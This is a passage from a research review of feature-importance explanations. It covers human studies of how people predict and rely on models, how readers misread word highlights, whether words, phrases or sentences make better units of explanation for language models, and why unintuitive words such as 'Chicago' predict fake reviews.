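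To study how people reason with importance scores, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting the outputs of models of wine quality, forest cover and income, each with five features. Everyone who saw signed scores came to compare the bars pointing toward each label and choose the label with more. One participant did this by counting colors. Because the scores roughly add up to the model's output, someone could use this method without seeing the feature names.

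People who saw only the size of each score, without its sign, had to think about the features. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values on the highest-scoring features. Others assigned a direction to each feature from experience and added up the results. Some looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the features' values, for example by choosing one label whenever "Vinegar Taint" scored higher than "Alcohol". This tends to fail because a feature's effect depends on its value. Some participants became confused, stopped using the explanation and went back to the few features that had seemed to matter before.

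Whether understanding the features helps people predict a model's output depends partly on the test. If people can see the explanation of the case they are predicting, they may only need to add up the importance scores. If they can't, they have to apply what they learned from earlier cases, which is easier when they understand the features and will see them again. Many researchers now use language models in place of people for these tests, because human studies are hard to scale up. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make correct predictions without using the explanation, in which case their success is no evidence that the explanation would help a person.

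None of these experiments changed the readability of the features while keeping the model and the scores the same. A direct test could show two groups the same scores, with feature names such as "years of education" for one group and "x12" for the other, then hide the explanations and ask both groups for predictions. Rossberg and colleagues came closest, but they also changed the model and asked for opinions instead of predictions.

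### Predicting a model and deciding well

Predicting a model's outputs is a different skill from making good decisions with its help. A loan officer may repeat a bad model's mistakes even if she can predict its every output, and may do well by following a good model she can't predict. The apartment experiments measured both skills. Participants who saw two weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed it no more closely than participants who were given an eight-feature model and saw no weights. On typical apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better on average by copying it.

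Seeing the weights also made it harder to catch mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they told some participants that the layout was unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the weights were also better at correcting the model in an experiment where they made their own estimates before they knew there was a model.

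Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a more general reason not to expect too much. Software computes an importance explanation from the input and the model's output. A perfect reasoner who already had both would learn nothing new from it. In their notation,

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

where R is the best average result that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, X is the features, Ŷ is the model's prediction and Z is the explanation. People are not perfect reasoners, so an explanation may still help them use what is in front of them. But they have to know enough about the features to do so, and the scores have to direct them to something they would otherwise have missed. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which gave people explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve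 the decisions.

### Using features to overrule a model

An explanation should be most valuable when the model is wrong, provided that the person notices. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people notice by asking 26 participants to think aloud while making decisions. Half used details such as age, occupation and working hours to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Everyone made 16 decisions alone, then repeated them with a model's predictions. Half of the predictions came with LIME scores, and the other half came with two similar people from the training data and their true incomes or professions. The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong on 6 of the 16.

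| | Alone | With predictions and LIME scores | With predictions and similar people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With LIME scores, people did better than they had alone when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. The second effect, called overreliance, was clear for biographies (p < .01) and less certain for income (p = .09). No group saw predictions without explanations, so the predictions themselves may have caused much of the effect. Comparing LIME scores with showing similar people avoids this problem, since both came with predictions. When participants had identified a profession correctly on their own and the model got it wrong, they kept their answer 41 percent of the time with LIME scores and 75 percent with similar people. These figures come from only 17 and 20 decisions, and most participants had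 experience with machine learning, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

The recordings suggest three ways people came to overrule the model. Some had a strong view of the answer before they considered the explanation. One participant knew that truck drivers can earn good money hauling private goods, and so ignored a contrary prediction. Others saw signs that the model was unreliable, for example that it had been wrong about both of the similar people. The third way was to disagree with how the model had used a feature, which depends on the features being interpretable. When the model labeled an "adjunct clinical lecturer" a professor, a participant objected that it had picked up on "university" and missed "adjunct", an objection that requires knowing what an adjunct is.

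Participants also used features that a list of scores for separate columns or words does not include. They worked out a person's career stage from age, education and occupation, or noticed a biography's writing style.

People sometimes chose the wrong answer even when they understood the features. Some rejected correct predictions because they disputed a single weight. In ten decisions about biographies, people with LIME scores switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong prediction. In three they agreed with the explanation, and in three they admitted that they had no strong view. In the other four they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the model anyway. One participant complained that the highlighting made them "think less", and another scanned the colored words instead of reading the biography.

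Examples of similar people may have worked better because they included the true answers, which are evidence about the world as well as the model. Guo and colleagues found something similar in medical data. They estimated how useful an explanation would be to a perfect reasoner who saw only that explanation, and found that similar patients gave more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP scores did.

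### What later decision studies found

Larger studies since then have mostly found the same small effects on accuracy. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each approved or rejected eight loan applications. Participants generally found the applicants' details easy to understand, but feature scores did not significantly improve their decisions (p = .035, above the study's stricter threshold of .01). They rated counterfactual explanations, which list changes to an application that would reverse the prediction, as harder to understand than feature scores, but their decisions were at least as accurate with counterfactuals.

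Whether feature scores help may depend on the reader as well as the model. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalyzed decisions by 242 people from this study and one about hiring. When the model was right, feature scores raised the odds of a correct decision by 46 percent compared with rules or general descriptions of the model. When the model was wrong and reported low confidence, feature scores reduced the share of people who copied the mistake from 28 to 11 percent among those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but raised it from 17 to 24 percent among those who do. This second result rests on 133 decisions and a p-value of .041, so it needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to design software.

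*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes earlier fact-checking findings similar to Chen and colleagues' results for biographies. Highlighting important words did little to help people judge whether claims were true, but it could lead them to accept wrong advice from an AI system. Accepting wrong advice would be a problem even if everyone interpreted the highlights correctly.

Many newer studies replace lists of scores with prose explanations, which can mention any feature the reader might understand, but this has not solved the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw only predictions or neutral explanations. In *Supporting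 Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0 percent of questions correctly alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation, yet their confidence still rose.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a somewhat better result. Prose explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The share of wrong advice they overruled fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a change small enough to be chance. According to the paper, these results do not show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, since people may simply have agreed with the AI more often. If both changes are real, explanations would add about 3 points of accuracy for people using an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, but none if the AI is right 30 percent of the time.

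## Are single words the right features for explaining a language model?

Explanations of text usually score one word at a time, because words are easy to delete, highlight and understand. But in the experiments with film and hotel reviews, highlighted words rarely helped people predict a model's output. This may be partly because a single word is too small a unit to explain much.

### What happens to "not good"

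Suppose a model gives each review a sentiment score, with positive numbers for praise. In this invented example, the score is 0 when the review contains neither "not" nor "good", 0.8 with "good" alone, −0.1 with "not" alone and −0.6 with both.

"Good" raises the output by 0.8 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.5 if "not" is already there, so its Shapley value is 0.15. "Not" lowers the output by 0.1 if it comes first and by 1.4 if it comes second, which averages to −0.75. The two values sum to −0.6, the total change from adding both words. But a reader would conclude that "good" counted slightly in the review's favor, when adding "good" to "not" lowered the output.

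The list leaves out the interaction, which is the part of the output that neither word produces separately:

v(both) − v("good") − v("not") + v(neither) = −0.6 − 0.8 + 0.1 + 0 = −1.3

Shapley values split this −1.3 evenly, so each word's score includes −0.65 that comes from the pair. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) uses "not good" as an example of a strong interaction. It defines two features as interacting if the model's output can't be written as a function of the first plus a function of the second. The paper points out that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all score features individually, so none of them reports interactions.

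The loss matters when someone wants to know what would happen if the text changed. A second model might add 0.15 for "good" and −0.75 for "not", whatever else the review contains. Its list of scores would be identical to the first model's. But if an editor deleted "not", the first model's output would rise to 0.8 and the second model's only to 0.15, and a reader couldn't tell from the list which to expect.

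Software can report a separate score for each pair of words, but the lists become too long to read. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs, and a 200-word review has 19,900 pairs and more than a million groups of three. Another option is to treat "not good" as one feature with a score of −0.6. This is easy to read and correct for this review, but it hides that "good" alone would have counted as praise. Someone also has to decide which words belong together.

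### Tokens and positions

Language models read tokens, which are often parts of words. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, object that tokens can be too fine for an explanation. Even software that aims at whole words can produce odd fragments. In an example from Hong and Roth (2026), *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a model answered a question about Social Darwinism with "pseudo-sciences", and the highest-scoring piece of the passage it was given was "pseudo". Adding up the scores of a word's pieces gives a more readable list, but as with one-hot columns, the sum may differ from the score the whole word would have received as a single feature.

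Explanations that look inside the model have a further problem, because the model mixes information from different words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update it layer by layer with information from other tokens. In the upper layers, the numbers at the position of "good" may already reflect the "not" before it. Attention weights control how much each position takes from the others. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a common method that scores the input by adding up these weights across all layers. But a large weight on the position of "good" in a late layer could mean that the model is using "good", "not good" or the whole sentence so far.

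### Deleting words creates text that nobody writes

Deletion avoids this confusion because it changes the input and measures the effect on the output. However, it can turn a sentence into a fragment. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, but deleting "good" leaves "the film was not", and LIME's random deletions may leave only "film not". The model still produces an output for these fragments, though its training did little to determine what that output should be.

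Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that removing words can corrupt the importance scores. Software often replaces a removed word with a mask token. If the training text never contained that token, the model's response to it depends partly on chance factors, such as the model's random initial weights. Two training runs could therefore produce models that agree on every ordinary review but disagree on masked ones. Their importance scores would differ for reasons unrelated to what they had learned about reviews, which most readers would not expect.

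Hase, Xie and Bansal compared five ways of removing words and found that some make the input more unusual than others do. They also proposed removing words from some of the training text so that the model learns to handle gaps, but this doesn't help someone explain a model that another company has already trained.

Another approach is to fill the gap with a plausible word. One of the methods compared in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* takes replacements from RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words. The result reads more naturally, but the score depends on the replacement. If RoBERTa replaces "good" with "great", the output will barely change and "good" will look unimportant. Sokol and Flach's patches of average color caused the same problem with images.

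### How people misread highlights

Even when importance scores are perfect, readers still have to interpret them correctly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this step separately. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews and told them that the shade of red behind each word showed its importance to a sentiment model. The shades were actually random. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Since the color was supposed to show the importance, nothing else about the word should have affected the rating.

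Color had by far the largest effect, with a test statistic (F) of 729. But three irrelevant factors also had effects that chance would rarely produce (p ≤ .0001 for each):

| Factor | F | Effect on the rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the word | 4.2 | Rises up to about eight letters, then falls |
| Length of the sentence | 1.8 | Lower for words in longer sentences |
| Number of sentences already seen | 2.1 | Rises during the session |

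The F values show that these distortions are small compared with the effect of color. Schuff and colleagues suspect that longer words seem more important because the colored area behind them is larger. Longer sentences show a wider range of shades, which may make people reluctant to give any one word a very high rating.

A fourth, more troubling effect is that participants gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings (p = .0065), apparently because they mixed their own view of what matters with what the color showed. One participant rated a period only 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because it was unclear why a period would be important. An explanation is often most useful when it shows that a model relies on something senseless, as LIME did with "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. Readers who discount implausible scores are likely to miss these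 cases.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and all three effects in the table appeared again. In a third study, 60 people saw scores from integrated gradients instead of random ones. Word length still affected how they rated colored words, but sentence length and repeated exposure had no significant effect.

The third study also tested two corrections. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colors, 50 with bar charts and 50 with adjusted colors. To adjust the colors, the researchers used the first study's results to darken words that people were likely to underrate and lighten those they were likely to overrate. Bar charts eliminated the effect of word length, since every word's bar has the same width. With adjusted colors, ratings stayed level over the session, but this is weak evidence that the adjustment helped, because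 ratings didn't change significantly over the session with ordinary colors in that study either. The adjusted colors also introduced a new distortion related to word length. Neither correction removed most of the other effects, including people's habit of judging a word's shade relative to the rest of the sentence.

How important a word seems to readers also depends on the shading of the words next to it. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) gave a similar rating task to 100 people, using 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. For the 64 people who saw random scores, a word seemed less important next to an unrelated word with a darker shade (p = .002 for the word on the left and .049 for the word on the right). The effect reversed when the word on the left belonged to the same phrase, so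 a dark "New" made a moderately shaded "York" seem more important (p = .038).

The other 36 people saw SHAP scores from a real model. Neighboring words influenced them too, but within phrases the effects came from the word on the right. Some of the p-values are close to .05 and the pattern differed between the two groups, so the study is stronger evidence that neighboring words matter than of how they matter. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should continue to score text word by word. If readers treat "New York" as one thing, giving it one score would at least spare them from combining two shades. The study didn't test whether this would work, because no group saw scores for whole phrases.

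### From sentences down to words

Using larger units also takes less computation, which matters when prompts are many pages long. MExGen, a method developed by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, starts with large units and breaks up only the important ones. It could be used, for example, to find which parts of a 30-sentence news article led a language model to write a particular summary.

MExGen first divides the article into sentences. It uses a grammar parser, which can later split those sentences into phrases and words.

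It then has to turn the summary into a number, because LIME and Shapley values explain numerical outputs. If the model reveals its probabilities, MExGen can use the average log probability that the model assigns to each token of the original summary:

S = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the article or an altered copy of it, y is the original summary and ℓ is the length of y in tokens. Many commercial models return only text. For these, MExGen has the model summarize each altered copy and measures how similar the new summary is to the original summary.

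The third step is to alter the article and see how S changes. The simplest version removes one sentence at a time. For example, if removing the third sentence lowers S from −0.4 to −1.6, that sentence scores 1.2. A version based on Shapley values removes each sentence in combination with its near neighbors only. A version based on LIME makes perhaps ten altered copies of the article for each sentence in it, changing only a few sentences in each copy, and fits a linear model to the results.

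Finally, MExGen splits the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, leaves the other sentences whole and repeats the scoring. If a 600-word text has 30 sentences of 20 words each and the software makes ten copies per unit, the first round takes 300 runs of the model. If two sentences are then split into words, scoring those 40 words and the other 28 sentences takes another 680 runs. Scoring all 600 words from the start would take 6,000 runs.

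In tests on summaries and questions about short passages, MExGen found the text that mattered to the output more reliably than existing adaptations of SHAP and LIME did. The largest model tested had 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The shortcuts also have predictable weaknesses. A method that combines only nearby sentences may miss a sentence near the end of an article that reverses a claim at the beginning. Two sentences that state the same fact, like two columns that record the same missed payment, could both score low in the first round and never reach the second.

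Repetition is common when software retrieves several documents and adds them to a prompt. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that crediting every repetition equally can suggest that the model drew on several independent pieces of evidence. Its proposed method credits a piece of text only for information about the next token that the rest of the prompt doesn't supply. If a decisive fact appears twice, this rule, taken literally, would give almost no credit to either copy. The low scores would correctly show that the model could do without either one of the copies, but they would mislead a reader who wants to know where the answer came from.

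Other recent methods also score sentences. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a small model on examples from the language model under study to predict which prompt and response sentences go together. The method can then identify influential prompt sentences without running the language model again, but its scores describe the small model and are only as accurate as that model's imitation of the language model. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* is for models that generate long chains of reasoning. The prompt may affect the answer only through intermediate sentences, so the method draws a graph that links each generated sentence to the prompt and to earlier generated sentences.

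When the features are retrieved passages, researchers can sometimes check an explanation against a known answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes tests in which a model is given passages that contradict what it learned in training. If the first passage supports the answer "Philadelphia", the second supports "Cleveland", and the model answers "Cleveland", it must have used the second passage, so a good explanation should give that passage the higher score. Sun and her co-workers tried four explanation methods on five models. Widely used methods based on gradients did poorly at identifying the passage. The best method in most cases was a new one that uses the activity of particular attention components. All four were sensitive to the passages' order and length, so a passage could score higher merely because of its position in the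 prompt.

### Do larger units explain more?

Another chapter of Sun's thesis compares explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. The models had to relate two texts, for example by deciding whether evidence supports a claim. If the claim mentions "the most populous county in the USA" and the evidence mentions "Los Angeles County", an explanation could list "USA" as a single word, link "USA" to "California", or link the two full phrases. Sun made 12 comparisons across two datasets, three scoring methods and two older language models, BERT and BART. Each kind of explanation could use the same number of words, so phrases had no advantage from being longer.

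Sun measured simulatability by training a second model to predict the first model's outputs from an input that included the explanation. Phrase pairs helped most in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The largest improvement over having no explanation was 7.9 points of F1, a measure of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. Phrase pairs also overlapped more with the text people marked as important than single words did.

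The faithfulness tests gave mixed results. When the software kept only the listed text and masked everything else, phrase pairs best preserved the model's prediction in 7 of 12 comparisons. When it masked the listed text and kept the rest, single words changed the prediction most often in 7 comparisons and word pairs in the other 5. It makes sense that phrase pairs never came first in the second test, because phrases include words like "the" and "in" that contribute little, so a fixed number of words covers fewer of the decisive ones. Both tests rely on masking, however, so they have the weakness that Hase, Xie and Bansal identified. A few isolated words surrounded by masks are probably a more unusual input for a model than a few complete phrases, which may have given phrases an advantage in the first test.

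Hong and Roth compared words with whole sentences as features. They used three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 1,204 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. A model answered the first question, and MExGen scored the sentences and words of the passage for their influence on the answer. GPT-5-mini predicted the model's answer to the second question, first without an explanation and then with one. The table shows how much each type of explanation raised the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

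| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Sentences look far more useful than words here, but some of the gain may have little to do with explanation. The judge had to predict how a model would answer a question about a passage, but the prompts that Hong and Roth print don't include the passage, so any sentence from it could supply missing facts. A sentence chosen at random raised the judge's accuracy by 4.5 points for Llama 3. The top-scoring sentence raised it much more, which suggests that the scores carried real information. Another possible explanation is that a sentence that answers one question about a passage is more likely than others to answer a second.

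Two further results from the same paper suggest caution. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the top sentence improved predictions of Llama 3 by only 3.9 points instead of 16.9, still better than the top word, which lowered accuracy by 0.1. Hong and Roth also trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three models, with or without explanations in its training data. The smaller model could read the passage when predicting, and sentence explanations changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. This test differs from the first in other ways, but the result is what we would expect if the judge had benefited mainly from seeing part of the passage. The results for step-by-step reasoning also fit this account. Mistral's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 slightly more than predictions of Mistral itself, which means that much of the reasoning must have been information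 about the passage.

A language model used as a judge can show whether an explanation contains information that a capable reader could use. If GPT-5-mini gains nothing from the word "pseudo", a person who hasn't read the passage probably won't either. But the judge can't show whether people would notice, understand or remember that information for the next case. It read explanations as plain sentences, so it couldn't misjudge colors as a person might. It also doesn't get tired or skip a long explanation, and the sentence explanations were more than three times as long as the word explanations. Hong and Roth leave open how closely a judge's predictions match human understanding. Sun's test has the same limit, since it used a trained model in place of a human reader.

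The evidence from people is indirect. Sun's thesis includes the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence*, in which participants decided whether to accept an AI system's verdict on a claim and could click to read two passages of evidence. About 64 percent opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. People who want to check an answer evidently want source text they can read and judge, which a list of words doesn't give them. But the passages had no importance scores, so the study doesn't show whether scores would have helped people choose what to read.

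The right unit also depends on what has gone wrong. Word scores revealed the newsgroup classifier's fault because it lay in single words, and a score for each whole post would have hidden it. But a doctor who wants to know which of five retrieved guidelines an answer came from would struggle to find out from scores for several thousand words. Scoring passages first and then splitting the important ones can serve both readers, as long as the first round doesn't discard the passage that matters. Some researchers instead score named concepts, such as "rude service", that a review can express in many different words.

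## What happens when readers understand a word but not why it matters?

A reader can understand a word but not see what it has to do with the prediction, and choosing better units of text doesn't help with that. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained classifiers on Amazon product reviews and found that the word "problems" counted as evidence of a positive review. They call such words unintuitive features, meaning features that help a model predict, continue to help on new data, and go against common sense. The second condition is meant to exclude accidental correlations. "Problems" is understandable but not meaningful, to use two of the ten properties that Zytek and colleagues listed.

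"Problems" can be a sign of a positive review because customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". This is an interaction, like "not good", and a score for the whole phrase would make the reason clear. Other words are harder to explain. "Fit" is a sign of a negative review for car products, because customers expect a part to fit and rarely mention it unless it doesn't. "Minutes" is a sign of a positive review for car products, which people install in minutes, and of a negative review for pet products, which may last only minutes.

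The best-known case is the word "Chicago", which is a strong sign of a fake in the hotel reviews that Arora and colleagues used, all of which concern Chicago hotels. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) suggest that people imagining a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) suggest that fake reviews promote the brand by repeating the hotel's full name, which includes the city. Both explanations could be true, and neither paper tests one against the other. When Qu, Guo and Wang trained a classifier on reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, city names were also among the strongest signs of a fake. But crowdworkers wrote the fakes in both datasets, and people who fake reviews for a living may write differently.

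### Highlighted words and fake reviews

Highlighting a word may not help people much if they can't see why it matters. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) asked groups of 80 crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person judged 20 reviews after three practice examples. Some saw the label predicted by a linear model that was right 87 percent of the time. Others saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted in shades of blue, which showed how much each word mattered but not which label it supported.

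| What people saw with the review | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights without the label improved accuracy only slightly, and people did significantly better with the label alone. The improvement may have come from the practice examples. One participant noticed that the practice review with the most "My's" and "I's" was fake and looked for the same pattern in the test.

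The label by itself accounts for about half of the 21-point gain from the label and highlights together. The highlights seem to have produced the other half mainly by persuading people to follow the label. People who saw both followed it 78.7 percent of the time. Someone who followed the label on a random 78.7 percent of reviews, and chose the opposite answer for the rest, would be right this often:

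0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

This is only 1.3 points below what participants achieved. Highlighting random words also made people follow the label more often than no highlights did, but less often than real highlights did (73.4 percent, p < .001). Lai and Tan conclude that people got some useful information from the weights. But people with real highlights did not follow correct labels significantly more often than wrong ones, so the real highlights may just have looked more convincing. Persuading people to follow the label raised their accuracy here because the model was much better than they were at the task.

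Lai and colleagues then tried teaching people the patterns before the test, in three experiments with 480 people each. One tutorial was a list of guidelines from research papers, for example that genuine reviews give more detail about the layout of a room. Others showed ten reviews with important words in red if they suggested a fake review and green if they suggested a genuine one. After a tutorial, people working without help were right about 60 percent of the time. People who saw the guidelines or randomly chosen examples did significantly better than people who had no tutorial, but the tutorials did not differ significantly from one another. Even so, 74 percent of those who took a tutorial found it useful.

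In the second experiment, everyone studied both guidelines and examples, then received different kinds of help during the test. Blue highlights made no significant difference. Red and green highlights raised accuracy to about 70 percent, and adding the model's label brought no significant further gain. Lai and colleagues see the red and green highlights as a way to help people while leaving the decision to them. However, the colors nearly reveal the model's label. A linear model will usually label a review fake if most of the highlights are red, so people can count colors, as in *CoAX*.

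The third experiment compared highlights from the linear model with highlights from BERT. BERT was more accurate (90.9 percent versus 86.3 percent), but people did better with the linear model's highlights. This fits the result from Arora and colleagues, whose participants learned most about BERT from a linear model trained to imitate it.

Lai and colleagues also interviewed 16 engineering students who had tried the tutorials. All 12 who had seen examples were confused about why the software had highlighted certain words, and made up reasons to help themselves remember. Seven of the 12 relied on memorizing words or matching patterns to complete the test. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." Another decided that the length of a review mattered, because nobody would bother to write more than five lines.

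### Finding and explaining unintuitive words

A text classifier has thousands of weights, and many of the largest belong to words such as "great" that need no explanation. In a 2024 study, Qu and colleagues identified unintuitive words by comparing each word's weight with what a person would expect. To avoid asking people about every word, they used BART to estimate how likely a word was to convey a positive opinion in reviews of a particular kind of product. A word counted as unintuitive if the classifier treated it as positive but BART gave it less than a 20 percent chance of being positive. Words that BART's estimates didn't clearly mark as positive or negative also counted. When five people judged each of 600 words as a check, their judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with BART's estimates.

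They then built three tools to explain why a word was predictive. The first was a pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative. The second was a set of 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word. The third was a list of short phrases. The software built each phrase by adding neighboring words, up to five on each side, until BART predicted the right sentiment with more than 80 percent confidence. It then selected common phrases that differed in meaning, such as "5 minutes to install".

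The experiment divided 300 people into six groups of 50. One group had no tool, three had one tool each, and two had the pie chart plus either reviews or phrases. Everyone judged four unintuitive words. For each word, they chose the sentiment it predicted, described situations where it would convey that sentiment, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence.

People without tools chose the right sentiment 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The pie chart, which displays the answer, helped people choose correctly and quickly. But people who saw only the chart were not significantly better at describing situations where the word would fit, and they did not find the system more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept that a feature is predictive without understanding why.

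Reading whole reviews took longer and did not help people choose the right sentiment, probably because seeing 25 reviews of each kind hides which kind is more common. Phrases helped people choose the right sentiment and describe realistic situations. Only the group with both phrases and the pie chart improved significantly on all three questions.

The third question is a weak measure of understanding because the right answer was always "yes", so anyone inclined to trust the system would do well. The descriptions are better evidence because people had to supply a reason themselves. Some of their reasons went beyond the phrases. One person explained a word's link to bad reviews by noting that customers "don't tend to be happy if something just works". However, no tool made people significantly more confident in their answers.

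### From words to patterns

Nearby words do less to explain why "Chicago" matters, because the reason probably lies in how people invent a hotel stay. An explanation can instead state the pattern in a sentence. Qu, Arguello and Wang tested this in 2025 with 220 crowdworkers, in an experiment that Qu, Guo and Wang summarize. People who read these sentences were significantly better at detecting fake reviews without a model's help than people who saw only the predictive words. Lai and colleagues had found no such advantage for guidelines over highlighted examples, perhaps because their participants could not remember so many guidelines.

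Qu, Guo and Wang describe how language models can come up with the patterns. They trained ten simple classifiers on overlapping parts of the Chicago reviews and kept the 30 words that were among the strongest signs of a genuine or fake review in all ten. They gave the whole list to four language models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked what habits of writing might lie behind it. The combined answers came to nine patterns, including these:

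| Words | Suggested pattern |
| --- | --- |
| "small", "large", "quiet", "bathroom", "floor", "breakfast" | Genuine reviews describe specific features that others could check |
| "location", "street", "river", "Michigan" | Genuine reviews mention concrete locations and local landmarks |
| "hotel", "Chicago", "millennium" | Fake reviews use general terms and prominent place or brand names |
| "husband", "vacation", "staying", "experience" | Fake reviews use family roles or staged stories to seem plausible |

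A language model can find a reason for almost any list of words. Here it classified "Michigan" as a local landmark and "millennium" as a prominent name, but a reader who knew only those two patterns could not have guessed which word belonged to which. So the researchers treated the patterns as conjectures and tested them.

Each language model first classified the Chicago reviews with and without the patterns in its prompt. Adding the patterns raised accuracy for all four models, by 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points. Because the 30 words came from these same reviews, this is evidence that the patterns describe this dataset, but not that they hold elsewhere.

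Accuracy also depended on where the patterns came from. Haiku 4.5 was right 66.9 percent of the time with no patterns and 69.6 percent with patterns based on the predictive words. Its accuracy fell to 62.7 percent with patterns it guessed from 60 sample reviews, and to 59.9 percent with patterns from its general knowledge. Plausible patterns can evidently make predictions worse, which is a good reason to test them before showing them to anyone.

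The next test used 240 genuine and 240 fake reviews of hotels in the three other cities. Using only Chicago reviews, the researchers had trained one classifier on words, one on the nine patterns and one on both. The table restates their results as numbers of reviews. F1 combines the share of fake reviews that a classifier flags with the share of flagged reviews that are fake.

| Features | Fakes caught, out of 240 | Genuine reviews wrongly flagged, out of 240 | Accuracy | F1 |
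| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 143 | 28 | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Patterns | 206 | 102 | 71.7% | 0.75 |
| Both | 160 | 26 | 77.9% | 0.75 |

Patterns alone had a higher F1 than words alone but lower accuracy, because they caught more fakes and produced many more false accusations. Adding patterns to words gave a stronger result, with 17 more fakes caught and two fewer false accusations.

It is less certain that the named patterns caused this improvement. To turn a pattern into a number, the researchers prompted Gemma 7B, a small language model, to write a hotel review that fit the pattern p. They then calculated how likely it was to produce the actual review r, word by word:

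P(r | p) = Π P(wᵢ | p, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Every additional word lowers this product, so it depends on the review's length and how ordinary its wording is, as well as on how well the review fits the pattern. A feature named "prominent place or brand names" may therefore partly measure length and ordinary wording. Qu, Guo and Wang argue that rough values are good enough if they improve predictions. That is reasonable for building a classifier, but rough values make the tests weaker evidence for the explanations. The tests also used all nine patterns together, so they don't show that the one about "Chicago" is right.

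Eight people judged hotel reviews with the help of a classifier's label and highlighted words, with and without a pattern beside each word. The words alone confused all eight. Some ignored them, and others invented reasons that had nothing to do with the classifier. With the patterns, all eight began to reason about writing habits instead of single words. Seven accepted the patterns that agreed with their own ideas about fake reviews and rejected the others.

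Qu, Guo and Wang describe this as support for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a model is. But people who accept only what they already believe will reject a pattern that is true but surprising, and the patterns were meant to explain surprises. Interviews with eight people can't show whether they trusted the classifier more when it was right.

### A pattern in the data may not be what the model uses

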